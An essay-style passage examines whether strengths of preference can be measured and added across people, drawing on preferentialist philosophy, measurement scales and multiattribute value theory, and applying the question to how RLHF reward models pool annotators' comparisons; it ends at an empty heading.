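# Adding strengths of preference across people in reward learning

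## What does it mean to add up strengths of preference across people?

Preferentialism is the view that value, or a person's well-being, consists in the satisfaction of preferences or desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) counts it among the welfarist theories, which identify intrinsic value with well-being. The entry links its rise to growing doubts that pleasure could be measured, which left utilitarian philosophers needing another basis for their theory. Few preferentialists think that every preference counts. Greaves and Lederman's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016) describes refined versions that count only preferences about a person's own life, and only those the person would have if rational and well informed. For example, a man may prefer to leave home at six because he wrongly thinks he has to in order to catch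 the seven o'clock train. Leaving at six satisfies his preference but doesn't make him better off.

A preferentialist also needs to account for the strength of desires. Greaves and Lederman think we can't measure how well a life goes by counting satisfied desires, because someone who badly wants a good job and mildly wants a new bicycle would then do equally well with either one. Using the percentage of desires satisfied fails for the same reason. The natural fix is to weight each satisfied desire by its strength and add the results. Greaves and Lederman report that most theorists have instead replaced single desires with preferences between whole options, so that the stronger desire shows up as a preference for the job without the bicycle over the bicycle without the job.

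A ranking may be enough for one person choosing between a job and a bicycle. But when two people want different things, the usual preferentialist rule uses strength of preference, meaning how much more a person wants one option than another. The rule weights each person's preference by its strength, adds the results across everyone affected, and selects the option with the larger total.

In *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Rabinowicz (2009) gives an example in which he has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, at his department, with no fixed time. The students are already waiting. The weather is beautiful and he would much rather cycle in than drive, but cycling takes longer and the students dislike waiting. Suppose his preference for cycling has strength +4, John's preference against it −3 and Mary's −2. The total is −1, so he ought to drive, even though his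 own preference is stronger than either of theirs. This rule differs from a vote, because if the students' numbers had been −2 and −1, the total would have been +1 and he could have cycled even though two of the three people opposed it. Adding the numbers requires a single scale that measures the strength of everyone's preferences. Rabinowicz calls the claim that such a scale exists "highly contentious" but grants it for the sake of argument.

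### Reward learning in four steps

A sum of much the same look turns up in machine learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on human judgements when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. It made its name with ChatGPT, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, now describes it as one part of a longer process, next to training on example answers and training on problems whose answers a program can check. The standard version runs like this:

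1. A language model receives a prompt and produces two or more responses.
2. An annotator, a person whose judgements serve as training data, compares two of the responses and marks the better one.
3. Developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons. A reward model is a second model, usually a language model with a small extra layer, that gives any response a single number as its score.
4. The developers train the original language model to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

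The third step needs some assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of responses A and B. The probability that an annotator picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability, because only the difference matters. To fit the scores, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' actual choices. This loss is about 0.31 for a comparison in which the chosen response leads by 1, and about 1.31 if it trails by 1. Training raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's.

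When the penalty for drift is weak, even a small difference in score between two responses can move a lot of probability from one to the other in the fourth step. In the ideal solution given in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the new model multiplies the original probability of each response by the exponential of a constant times the response's score, and the constant grows as the penalty gets weaker.

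The formula gives each option A a single score, r(A), shared by all annotators. Halpern and colleagues say the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy observations of a common truth. That is reasonable when the prompt is an arithmetic problem. But when people disagree because they want different things, fitting one score to all of them determines whose wishes prevail, even if nobody intended it to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that Bradley–Terry reward learning can behave like a hidden *social welfare function*, the economists' term for a rule that ranks options for a group based on how its members fare.

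Some researchers make the sum explicit. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) holds that a reward model should recover the average utility of a varied population. It cites a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which says that a group's preferences must follow the sum of its members' utilities under certain conditions. For a fixed population, the average and the sum rank options identically. But the ordinary training data contain no strengths to add because, as *ResponseRank* (2025) observes, standard RLHF records which of two responses is preferred but not by how much. Some early projects asked annotators to mark their preference on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, but according to Lambert, the developers reduced the answers to better or worse before training.

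### Scales, thermometers and rods

Whether a sum of strengths of preference means anything depends on what the numbers represent. Economists once took utility to be an amount of pleasure, but around the start of the twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure such an amount. In modern use, utilities are numbers assigned to options to represent one person's preferences, and they need not measure pleasure or well-being. How much the numbers represent about those preferences depends on the type of scale.

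On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. If someone ranks tea above coffee above water, the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, 1 represent that ranking equally well. So would any other numbers in the same order, which means the sizes of the gaps between them carry no information.

On an interval scale, comparisons of differences are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with temperature, where the step from 27°C to 29°C is the same size as the step from 41°C to 43°C. In Fahrenheit, both steps are 3.6 degrees. The zero and the unit are free choices, so 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C; the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. If u is one acceptable set of numbers, so is au + b, for any positive a and any b. A ratio scale has a natural zero, which leaves only the unit free. Length has such a scale, so twelve metres is twice as long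 as six metres even when both are measured in feet.

Most attempts to measure preference are meant to produce an interval scale, usually from a person's choices between gambles. These choices show how large one of that person's preferences is relative to another of their own.

Another distinction, easily confused with this one, is between extensive and intensive quantities. A quantity is extensive if there is some way of combining the things that have it, known as concatenation, that addition represents. Length and volume are extensive. Two one-metre rods laid end to end are two metres long, and a litre of water poured into another litre makes two litres. Temperature is intensive. It comes in degrees, but it does not increase when the things that have it are combined, so if both litres are at 40°C, the combined water is also at 40°C. This remains true on the Kelvin scale, which has a natural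 zero and therefore meaningful ratios, since combining two bodies at 300 kelvin does not make one at 600.

In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) challenges talk of total well-being by noting that some things, such as beauty, do not seem to come in amounts that one can add. He argues that making sense of a sum of well-being requires finding a natural way of combining, or concatenating, its bearers that satisfies the axioms of extensive measurement. Adding strengths of preference seems to require the same. For example, two people's mild wishes for a window seat do not seem to combine into one strong wish that anybody has.

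### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Three annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, A and B. Ana prefers A to B by 3. Ben and Chloe each prefer B to A by 1. If a preference for A counts as positive, the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = +1, so A wins.

Now halve all of Ana's numbers, which amounts to measuring her preferences in a unit twice as large.

| | Strength of preference for A over B | The same, with Ana's numbers halved |
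|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | +1.5 |
| Ben | −1 | −1 |
| Chloe | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | +1 | −0.5 |

B now wins by 0.5, although no one's preferences have changed. Ana still prefers A, and if she placed a third response, C, a third of the way up from B to A, it is still there. An interval scale does not fix the unit, so both columns describe her equally well, and her preferences alone could not show that either one is correct.

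Multiplying Ana's utilities by a positive factor k changes the sum to 3k − 2, which is above zero only when k is more than two thirds, so which response the sum favors depends on k. Changing her zero point has no such effect. If 10 is added to her utility for every response, the difference between A and B is still 3. The sum therefore requires unit comparability, which means that a difference in one person's utility can be compared in size with a difference in another's. It does not require level comparability, which means that one can compare how well off two people are.

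Adding up strengths of preference assumes more than a shared unit. It also assumes that each person's preference has a size, so that "3" is a fact about Ana before anyone compares her with Ben. Burdman argues in *Dimensions of Desire Strength* that desires are stronger or weaker along several dimensions, including how long they persist and how often they return, and that no single dimension is intrinsically privileged. If that is right, "3" is incomplete until someone says which dimension it measures.

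Even if a strength of preference has a size, adding it to another might not be meaningful. Temperatures can be measured exactly, for example, but the sum of two temperatures isn't meaningful even when both thermometers have the same markings. Whether strengths of preference can be added similarly depends on the quantity itself, so the question would arise even if everyone used the same unit.

The halving exposed a problem with the units themselves. Greaves and Lederman trace it to the fact that a preference theory begins with a separate ranking for each person, and no obvious structure connects Ana's ranking to Ben's. A hedonist, who cares about pleasure, can at least look for similar brain states in Ana and Ben.

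Even then, addition is only one rule among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five common ways of dealing with conflicting preferences, and three of them give different answers here. Adding the original numbers selects A. Majority rule selects B, two to one. Letting every conflict cancel out makes A and B equally good. The other two are to weigh the preferences by intuition and to have the parties talk until at least one of them changes their preference. Someone could accept that Ana's preference really is three times as strong as Ben's and still think that Ben and Chloe should get their way.

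Arguments about one of these matters often assume an answer to another. One example is an argument from the philosopher Richard Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981), which Rabinowicz examines. Hare imagines a motorist who wants to move someone else's bicycle to make room for his car. If the motorist fully knows how much the cyclist would mind, Hare claims, he acquires an equally strong wish not to have this done to him if he were in the cyclist's place. The conflict is then between two of the motorist's own wishes, and he can settle it as he would any other, by letting the stronger win. This is an argument for the rule of balancing, but it assumes that the two strengths sit on a common scale, so it can't be used to answer anyone who doubts that they do. Rabinowicz also reports a gap in the argument even if that assumption is granted. The motorist's two wishes concern different situations, one actual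 and one imagined, so they do not yet conflict.

### A presumption of the method

Machine learning researchers mostly didn't ask these questions while they were developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) traced the ideas behind RLHF from seventeenth-century logic and Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures to modern control theory, and listed the assumptions and presumptions it inherits. They defined assumptions as the explicit premises of some theoretical literature and presumptions as the implicit premises of common practice. Their list includes the assumption that all preferences can be quantified and measured, and the presumption that one model can represent many users by "aggregating and comparing individual utilities."

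The placement seems right, because measuring preferences within one person has a long theoretical literature, whatever one thinks of the results, while pooling annotators' preferences began with the engineering of these systems. In a note to the entry, Lambert and colleagues add that economists disagree about whether preferences can be aggregated at all, and that RLHF practice is looser than the economics it borrows from. Their paper is a conceptual history with no experiments, so it is evidence about what the builders of these systems left unstated, but it does not settle whether the presumption is false. The presumption has drawn more scrutiny since 2023. Halpern and colleagues survey work on which aggregation rule reward learning applies, and in the 2026 textbook Lambert calls conflicts over combining preferences across people central to how developers now build their datasets.

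## Can one person's preference strengths be measured and added?

The problem of shared units does not arise within one person, because the same person supplies all the numbers. The two standard ways to get those numbers are to infer strength of preference from the person's choices between gambles and to ask her to compare the sizes of her own preferences.

### Gambles and gaps

Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, use the example of a new doctor with job offers in five cities who, for the moment, thinks only about location. She likes San Francisco best and Ann Arbor least. An analyst could find her utility for Boston with a *standard gamble*:

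1. Give San Francisco a utility of 100 and Ann Arbor a utility of 0.
2. Offer her a choice between Boston for certain and a lottery that gives San Francisco with probability p and Ann Arbor otherwise.
3. Vary p until she doesn't mind which she gets.
4. Set Boston's utility equal to the lottery's average utility, which is 100p.

Suppose she stops minding at p = 0.8. Boston then has a utility of 80.

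A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justifies the last step. It requires that she rank all lotteries consistently. If she ranks one option between two others, she must consider some lottery over those two exactly as good as the middle option. And if she prefers one lottery to another, she must still prefer it after the analyst mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she had a utility for each outcome and always took the lottery with the higher average utility.

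The analyst chose 100 and 0 arbitrarily. With 30 for San Francisco and 10 for Ann Arbor, the same answer would have put Boston at 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26. Changing the zero and unit rescales every lottery's average in the same way and keeps the lotteries in the same order, so her choices between lotteries fix her utilities only on an interval scale.

The second method uses no lotteries. The analyst asks a person which of two improvements is bigger, for example moving from Boston to San Francisco or moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, call a function v that assigns numbers to outcomes a *measurable value function* if v(w) − v(x) is greater than v(y) − v(z) exactly when she thinks going from x to w is a bigger improvement than going from z to y. In Smith and Dyer's example, the doctor's values are 100 for San Francisco, 60 for Boston, 40 for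 Los Angeles, 15 for Chicago and 0 for Ann Arbor.

These numbers also form an interval scale, because changing the zero or the unit doesn't change which gaps are larger. Other changes can, even if they keep the cities in the same order. For example, squaring the values changes the gap between San Francisco and Boston from 40 to 6,400 and the gap between Boston and Ann Arbor from 60 to 3,600, so going from Boston to San Francisco becomes the larger improvement.

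However, five cities are too few to fix the values completely. Chicago's value could change from 15 to 16 without altering any comparison between gaps. Gerasimou (2019) points out in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* that the theory needs either a rich, in effect infinite, set of options or a finite set with equal spacing between neighbours. Where the options vary smoothly, an analyst can solve this problem by asking for midpoints. She might ask for the salary at which the step up from the lowest salary is as big as the remaining step to the highest, and then split each half in the same way.

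### Three oranges for certain

The doctor's utility for Boston was 80 when she chose between gambles and 60 when she compared improvements. The two numbers can differ without her having made a mistake. Dyer and Sarin give the example of someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble gives four oranges on average, but she values it the same as three, so economists would ordinarily classify her as risk averse. But perhaps going from no oranges to three is as big an improvement for her as going from three to eight. If each improvement counts as 1, then v(0) = 0, v(3) = 1 and v(8) = 2, and the gamble has an average value of 1, the same as three oranges for certain. Dyer and Sarin call her *relatively risk neutral* because her choice is explained by her getting less out of each further orange, without any dislike of risk.

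If those values stay the same but she instead finds the gamble exactly as good as two oranges for certain, she does dislike risk, because she gives up value to avoid it. If she finds the gamble as good as three and a half oranges, she is still risk averse by the ordinary definition, because three and a half is less than four, but she likes risk relative to her strengths of preference.

The general version compares the utility function from gambles, u, with the measurable value function, v. The ordinary measure of risk aversion at x is −u″(x)/u′(x), the rate at which the slope of u falls, relative to the slope itself. Dyer and Sarin compute the same ratio for v, −v″(x)/v′(x), and a person is relatively risk averse wherever the ratio for u is larger. *Group Preference Aggregation Rules Based on Strength of Preference*, an earlier paper in the same line of work, warned that u and v need not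 be related in any particular way.

A preferentialist who wants to weight preferences by their strength therefore has to choose between the functions. Moving the doctor from Ann Arbor to Boston is four times as big an improvement as moving her from Boston to San Francisco by the gamble numbers, but only one and a half times as big by her own comparisons. Gerasimou quotes the decision theorist Paul Schoemaker, who calls the gamble-based function "a compound mixture" of strength of preference and attitude to risk. If he is right, weighting by gambles gives extra weight to a cautious person's wish to avoid the worst outcome merely because she is cautious. Dyer and Sarin report that Harsanyi took the opposite view, that strength alone should determine choices between lotteries. They also cite Sarin's result that gambles reveal strength only if the person's ranking of differences in one possible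 state of the world doesn't depend on what she would get in the others. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't guarantee this condition.

The method of comparing improvements leaves out risk, but no choice the doctor makes can confirm her answers. The economist Mark Machina said that if asked to compare the strengths of two preferences, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant". In Smith and Dyer's paper, which is written as an argument between the two, Dyer answers that people are quite willing to compare improvements and find the comparison meaningful. That is some evidence, but people could also be willing to answer if they were making up the sizes on the spot.

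One could try to make the comparison concrete by using money. If the doctor would be equally happy with $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, then living in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is worth $20,000 to her. Smith and Dyer show that the simple version of this method assumes that each further dollar adds the same value, and that she wouldn't pay more for a better city if her salary were higher, though she might.

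Gerasimou defends the more modest view that people can say "I prefer A to B more than I prefer C to D" but not how many times more. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, his model requires only that her preference for A over C be at least as strong as each of the other two. Any measurable value function also requires the strength of that preference to equal the sum of the other two strengths. The numbers in Gerasimou's model form only an ordinal scale. If people can report only the order of their preference strengths, even one person's strengths can't serve as weights in a sum.

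### Strong in which way?

Both methods assume that strength is one thing. Burdman considers three traditional accounts of strength and finds that each captures something real. In the first, strength is how intensely a desire feels. In the second, it is how highly the person values what she desires, either in her considered judgement or in how powerfully getting it reinforces her behaviour. In the third, it is how much the desire inclines her to act.

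A desire can be strong on one dimension, such as how intensely it is felt, and weak on another, such as how much it inclines someone to act. A psychiatrist may feel a more intense attraction to a patient than she ever feels towards her career, and still want the career more. Smokers report stronger cravings when they expect a cigarette soon, although how much they want to smoke seems not to have changed, only their expectations. Someone may want a distant war to end and think about it all day, yet feel no inclination to act because nothing she does would help. Burdman adds that people with addictions rarely rate their cravings near the top of the scale, and that much of the difficulty comes from how often the cravings return. He concludes that the right dimension to use in a given case depends only on practical purposes.

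His cases show that the dimensions are conceptually distinct, but not how often they diverge, and he allows that they may be causally linked. If they usually rise and fall together, one number could be a fair summary. A preferentialist could also accept that strength has several dimensions and reply that a theory of well-being has its own purpose, which determines which dimension is relevant. She would then need to argue that satisfying a desire does more good when the desire is stronger on that dimension, and the argument for felt intensity would be rather different from the one for inclination to act.

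Standard gambles rely on choices, so they mostly measure the inclination to act, which may not match the strength of a desire. In *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) argues that severe depression can suppress the motivating force of a person's desires without weakening the desires themselves. On a desire theory, this would explain why depression is so bad for people, since it leaves them unable to pursue what they still strongly want. An analyst who inferred the strength of desires from a depressed person's choices would give those desires low weights and miss much of the harm.

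The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) thinks preferences are the wrong thing for utilitarians to add up. In his blog post *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, he imagines someone who has only two options, a brownie and ice cream, and prefers the brownie. Given any two lotteries over these, she takes the one with the better chance of a brownie, whether her preference is strong or weak. Adding a third option would reveal only the relative sizes of her preferences. Pruss also argues that a utilitarian who counts desire satisfaction needs a zero, because adding a person to the population is good only if her total is positive. Preferences have no zero. Desires might have one if they have a mental intensity, but Pruss doubts that numbers can capture that intensity, though he gives little argument for this doubt. Measurable value functions still don't provide the zero he requires, since their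 zero is arbitrary too.

One candidate for a natural zero is indifference. Rossi (2011), in *Degrees of Preference and Degrees of Preference Satisfaction*, uses it to argue against a standard view, that someone's preferences are satisfied to the degree that she prefers what actually happens. The natural zero of intensity is a prospect she doesn't care about either way, and the natural zero of satisfaction is the bottom of her ranking. Suppose a bride wants sun on her wedding day and doesn't care whether a stranger's coin lands heads. If she prefers sun to heads, she also prefers heads to no sun, so heads can't be at the bottom. The two zeros coincide only for someone who ranks everything equally. If sun is at +5, heads at 0 and no sun at −5, heads has no intensity but is halfway up the ranking. A theory that uses one number for both intensity and satisfaction therefore implies that heads,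 which she doesn't care about, either half satisfies her or doesn't satisfy her at all.

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, treats a desire's intensity and its degree of satisfaction as separate quantities and multiplies them. A desire for chocolate with intensity 10 that is satisfied to degree r contributes 10r to a person's total, where r runs from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. Skow introduced these degrees to solve a puzzle about the total. Suppose someone's other desires total −6 and she also wants, with intensity 10, to be badly off. If this desire is satisfied, her total is +4, so she isn't badly off and the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, her total is −16, so she is badly off and the desire is satisfied. Degrees of satisfaction allow a consistent answer. For instance, if a total of −3 satisfies her desire to degree 0.3,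 the desire contributes 3, and her total is −6 + 3 = −3.

### Ladders, Bach and a daily injection

Skow's formula belongs to a family of *summative* theories, which treat how well a life goes as a sum over desires. In the version he starts from, each period during which a person has a satisfied desire adds the desire's intensity times the period's length. Periods of frustration subtract in the same way. Heathwood writes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that desire theorists agree less about whether duration matters than about whether strength does. Burdman's view makes duration awkward to include, since multiplying strength by duration counts a desire's persistence twice if lasting longer is part of what makes it stronger.

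Adding preference strengths also requires deciding which desires to count. For example, a woman wants to rescue her cat from the roof. She wants a ladder, and wants to climb it, only so that she can reach the cat. If each desire has strength 5 and all three count, the rescue is worth 15. If the cat had been within reach, the rescue would have been worth 5. Most people would find it odd for a rescue to do her more good because it took more steps.

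Skow avoids this by counting only *intrinsic* desires, those for things a person wants for their own sake. Mariqueo-Russell stays neutral on whether to exclude instrumental desires. The line between the two kinds is hard to draw, and some philosophers suspect that there are no instrumental desires. In some cases, satisfying an instrumental desire also seems to benefit a person. Many desires are mixed. For example, a man can want to run both for his health and because he likes running, and there is no obvious way to tell how much of the desire's strength belongs to each.

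Desires can still overlap after instrumental ones are left out. Suppose someone wants to hear some Bach tonight, with strength 4, and wants to hear the *Goldberg Variations*, with strength 6. Neither is a means to the other, but hearing the *Goldberg Variations* satisfies both. Adding the strengths gives 10, which seems too high if the wish for Bach is already part of the wish for this piece. One could instead count 4 for hearing any Bach and only 2 more for hearing this piece. But to find the 2, she has to compare whole evenings: one with the *Goldberg Variations*, one with other Bach and one with neither. The strengths of the separate desires are then derived from her preferences between whole evenings, so adding them only recovers preferences she has already stated.

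Derek Parfit's addiction case, in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), is an objection to summative theories that applies even where the list of desires is clear. Parfit imagines offering you a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you will always be able to satisfy at once. Neither the injection nor its after-effects are pleasant or painful, and otherwise your life goes on as before. If each morning's desire has strength 8, the drug adds 2,920 to your total every year. A summative theory therefore implies that the drug makes your life go better, and that with enough mornings the injections could outweigh nearly anything else you care about. Hardly anyone would accept the drug for that reason.

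Parfit recommends counting only *global* desires, meaning desires about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. Most people would prefer the life without the drug, and on a global theory that preference decides which life is better for them, however many mornings there are. But this doesn't get rid of addition altogether. A wish for a good career and a wish for a happy marriage are both about parts of a life considered as a whole, and someone who can't have both needs a way to combine them. The theory avoids addition only if it relies on a single ranking of complete lives. People must then have preferences between complete lives, and someone who has never thought beyond next year may not have any.

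A defender of summative theories could also reply that getting an injection only removes a frustration, so each morning ends at zero. This blocks the addiction case, but satisfying any other desire would also only bring a person back to zero, so a life of fulfilled ambitions would be no better than a life without desires. Preferences alone don't fix a zero, so the theorist can't use them to decide whether to accept this reply.

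Another reply uses Heathwood's distinction between desire in the behavioural sense, which covers anything that motivates a person, and genuine attraction, which also involves enthusiasm or appeal. If only genuine attractions count and the addict merely feels driven to inject, the daily injections add nothing. Mariqueo-Russell, who discusses the distinction in connection with self-sacrifice, doubts that it holds up, since one desire can lose its appeal and regain it while keeping the same object. It also seems wrong to say that people with mild anhedonia, who feel little enthusiasm for anything, have no desires that matter to their well-being. Nor does the reply cover a version of the case in which the addict wakes up delighted at the prospect of injecting.

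### Accuracy and clarity

Suppose now that a person has two distinct desires, neither of them instrumental, and that they don't overlap. She is reading an answer to a technical question and wants it to be accurate and clear. Her values, measured from an answer that is neither, are:

| | Unclear | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 0 | 3 |
| Accurate | 4 | 10 |

Adding the separate values gives 7 for an answer that is both accurate and clear, but she values it at 10. Clarity is worth 3 to her in an inaccurate answer and 6 in an accurate one, which makes sense because clear writing helps most when what it explains is true. Adding the values can therefore rank answers incorrectly. If she values an unclear, inaccurate answer with working code at 8, the sum ranks it above the accurate, clear answer, even though she prefers the accurate, clear one.

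The condition that fails here is *difference independence*. An attribute is difference independent of the others if an improvement in it is equally large whatever their levels are. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Sarin, 1979) sets out conditions for adding measured values, and Smith and Dyer explain why practitioners often overlook difference independence. A weaker condition, *preferential independence*, requires only that preferences about some attributes not depend on the levels of the rest. The reader of the technical answer meets this weaker condition because she prefers accuracy whether or not the answer is clear, and clarity whether or not it is accurate.

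With three or more attributes, preferential independence among all of them guarantees that some additive function ranks the options correctly, but the numbers in that function need not match strengths of preference. In Smith and Dyer's example, a person values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is quality of health between 0.2 and 1, l is years of life and u(c) is the value of what she consumes. With u(c) held at 1, raising her health from 0.2 to 1 is worth 1.6 if she has 4 years to live and 5.6 if she has 49. Taking logarithms turns the product into an additive function that keeps every life in the right order but changes the gaps between them. If an analyst asks her for the health level halfway between 0.2 and 1, she will naturally say 0.6. In the additive function the halfway level is about 0.45, which she could reach only by working through difficult trade-offs between health and years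 of life. An analyst who uses 0.6, asks about the other attributes in the same way and adds the results can rank whole lives wrongly.

Smith and Dyer think this happens easily in practice. They discuss a US Air Force study that used an additive function with 134 attributes to evaluate 43 proposed systems. The project teams agreed on the shape of each attribute's curve, and the analysts said only that they had used standard techniques. Those techniques assume difference independence, whether or not anyone has checked that it holds.

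Adding utilities for gambles requires a parallel condition, *additive independence*. Suppose the technical reader can choose between two lotteries. The first gives her an even chance of both accuracy and clarity or neither, and the second gives her an even chance of accuracy alone or clarity alone. Both give her a one-half chance of each quality, so she would be indifferent between them if her utilities added up. If instead the numbers in the table are her utilities, the first lottery averages 5 and the second averages 3.5, so she prefers the first.

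A defender of addition can try a different formula, such as adding the two values and a quarter of their product, which fits the table: 4 + 3 + ¼ × 4 × 3 = 10. Smith and Dyer describe a weaker independence condition that allows such multiplicative forms. Under this condition, the other attributes may change the sizes of differences but not their order. *On the Difference Between the Cardinalities of Measurable Value Functions*, a later correction, showed that Dyer and Sarin's theorem about these forms needs a further technical condition. Smith and Dyer also suggest redefining the attributes until difference independence holds. For the technical answer, one might replace accuracy and clarity with how much correct information the reader takes away.

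The preferentialist's most direct reply is to treat the combination as a further object of desire. The reader wants accuracy with strength 4, clarity with strength 3 and the two together with strength 3, and these three desires add up to 10. This always works if the formula has a term for every combination, which means three terms for two attributes and 1,023 for ten. But such a formula can reproduce any values at all, so the claim that strengths add no longer rules anything out.

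The extra term doesn't always look like a desire, either. Suppose someone values tea at 4, coffee at 3 and having both at 5. The combination needs a term of −2, even though she has no aversion to having both. She'd be pleased to get both, only less pleased than the sum implies, because either drink would give her most of what she wants. A further desire is more believable for accuracy and clarity, since someone can want an explanation that is both true and understandable as a single thing. A preferentialist might therefore accept the extra term where the person would recognise the desire as her own, and otherwise assign a value to the combination as a whole.

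An annotator who compares complete responses can rate an accurate and clear answer at 10 without adding separate scores for accuracy and clarity.

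## Can an intensive quantity be added at all?

An annotator who scores whole responses doesn't have to add up her own desires, but a developer who pools her scores with other people's still has to add the scores. Around 1900, philosophers argued about whether this kind of addition makes sense for pleasure. The objectors held that pleasure is an intensive quantity, like temperature, so two pleasures can't be added any more than two temperatures can. If they were right, and preference is like pleasure, giving every annotator the same unit wouldn't make it meaningful to add their scores.

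### Pea soup and turtle soup

Utilitarians of the period wanted to maximize the surplus of pleasure over pain. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick explained that they had to assume pleasures and pains have definite sizes relative to each other. He allowed that some kinds of pleasure might be so great that no amount of a lesser kind could outweigh them, but he thought that people ordinarily take any two pleasures to stand in a finite ratio. A weak pleasure would then balance a strong one if it lasted long enough. Utilitarians also had to assume a "hedonistic zero", a neutral feeling relative to which pleasures count as positive and pains as negative. Sidgwick thought people must pass through this state, at least for a moment, whenever they go from pleasure to pain, unless the change is abrupt.

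The British idealists, who drew on Hegel, rejected the calculation. In *Ethical Studies*, Bradley (1876) called the sum of pleasures a fiction. Pleasures are gone once felt, unlike apples, which a boy can keep in his arms as he gathers more. So nobody ever has the whole collection of pleasures, and until death there is always another to come.

This shows that nobody enjoys the whole sum at once, but a sum doesn't require that. Someone who walks ten kilometres on Monday and fifteen on Tuesday has walked twenty-five, although Monday's walk is over. Bradley conceded part of the point in a later note. He had assumed that hedonists couldn't aim at anything general because pleasures exist only as passing feelings, but he admitted that this doesn't follow, since they could aim at the greatest surplus of pleasure in whatever period they can foresee.

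One could similarly object that nobody has Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's preferences together. The reply is that three people who each walk ten kilometres cover thirty between them, even if none of them could walk thirty. But both replies rely on distances adding up, and the objection from intensity is that pleasures don't.

J. S. Mackenzie followed Bradley and another idealist, T. H. Green, in denying that pleasures have a sum. Hastings Rashdall answered in 1899 that pleasure differs from felt heat. This removes the comparison with heat but doesn't show that pleasures add up, since beauty also differs from felt heat and it doesn't follow that beauties add up. According to Sturch (2001), in *Arithmetic and goodness*, Rashdall defended sums by citing cases where they clearly apply. One such case might be two hours of the same mild pleasure, which seem to contain twice as much pleasure as one hour.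 But the doubling there comes from the duration, and a preference doesn't become twice as strong by lasting twice as long, so the example doesn't help a preferentialist much. Sturch thinks that sums work only when we compare like with like, and that it is hard to assign quantities to values without being arbitrary.

McTaggart (1901), in *Studies in Hegelian Cosmology*, stated the objection more exactly by saying that quantities add only if the difference between any two of them is a third quantity of the same kind. The difference between a five-metre rod and a three-metre rod is itself a length, two metres, which one could saw off. But the difference between two pleasures isn't pleasant, and the difference between two temperatures isn't hot.

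McTaggart was an idealist too, but he thought the objection failed, partly because nobody can do without such sums. A man choosing between two equally expensive and wholesome dinners expects a series of pleasures from each, dish by dish, and McTaggart couldn't see how he would choose except by adding them. He argued that philosophers who judged actions by how close they came to perfection needed sums too. Suppose a boy would learn better manners and a purer Latin style at one school, and greater industry and bodily vigour at another. Unless his parents can compare the sums of these perfections, either choice is unreasonable. The same is true of deciding whether to educate a few people thoroughly or many people slightly. He concluded that if it is illegitimate to add intensive quantities, all ethics becomes meaningless.

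That conclusion is too strong. The diner can compare the two dinners as wholes, and he may do better that way, since adding separate values can rank wholes wrongly, as it did with the accurate and clear answer. The parents can do the same by imagining the boy after each school. The choice between educating a few and educating many is harder, because the gains go to different people, but a rule that gave priority to the least educated would settle it without a sum. Even if ethics did need sums, that wouldn't show that such sums exist.

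McTaggart's more direct reply starts from his certainty that turtle soup gave him more than twice as much pleasure as pea soup. He granted that nobody could have the excess as a pleasure by itself. But it is still an amount of pleasure, so there could be a separate pleasure, C, of exactly that size. The pleasure of turtle soup would then equal the pleasure of pea soup plus C. It didn't worry him that nobody could judge one pleasure to be 3.77 times as great as another, because measurements of length are approximate too.

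McTaggart is right about precision, but the rest of his argument would work equally well for temperature. A body at 300 kelvin is 100 kelvin hotter than a body at 200, and there could be a third body at exactly 100. The arithmetic is correct, but putting the two colder bodies together can't produce one at 300. McTaggart has shown only that the numbers can stand in the right relation if there is a zero from which to measure C. Having both pea soup and C might still not be as pleasant as having turtle soup, because the second treat might spoil the first.

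Bernard Bosanquet, another idealist, answered that rebutting the objection does not supply a unit. This seems fair, because even if pleasures can be summed in principle, someone still has to define the unit. Sidgwick's remark about duration suggests that, for pleasure, the unit could be a minute of some standard mild pleasure, with a stronger pleasure counted as the number of standard minutes that would balance it.

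A preferentialist can't use that unit if the length of a desire doesn't matter, and has no neutral feeling to serve as a zero. But preference has an advantage over pleasure, because the difference between two strengths of preference can itself be a strength of preference, as McTaggart's opponents demanded. If Ana prefers A to B with strength 3 and C to B with strength 1, the difference of 2 is how strongly she prefers A to C.

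### Five axioms

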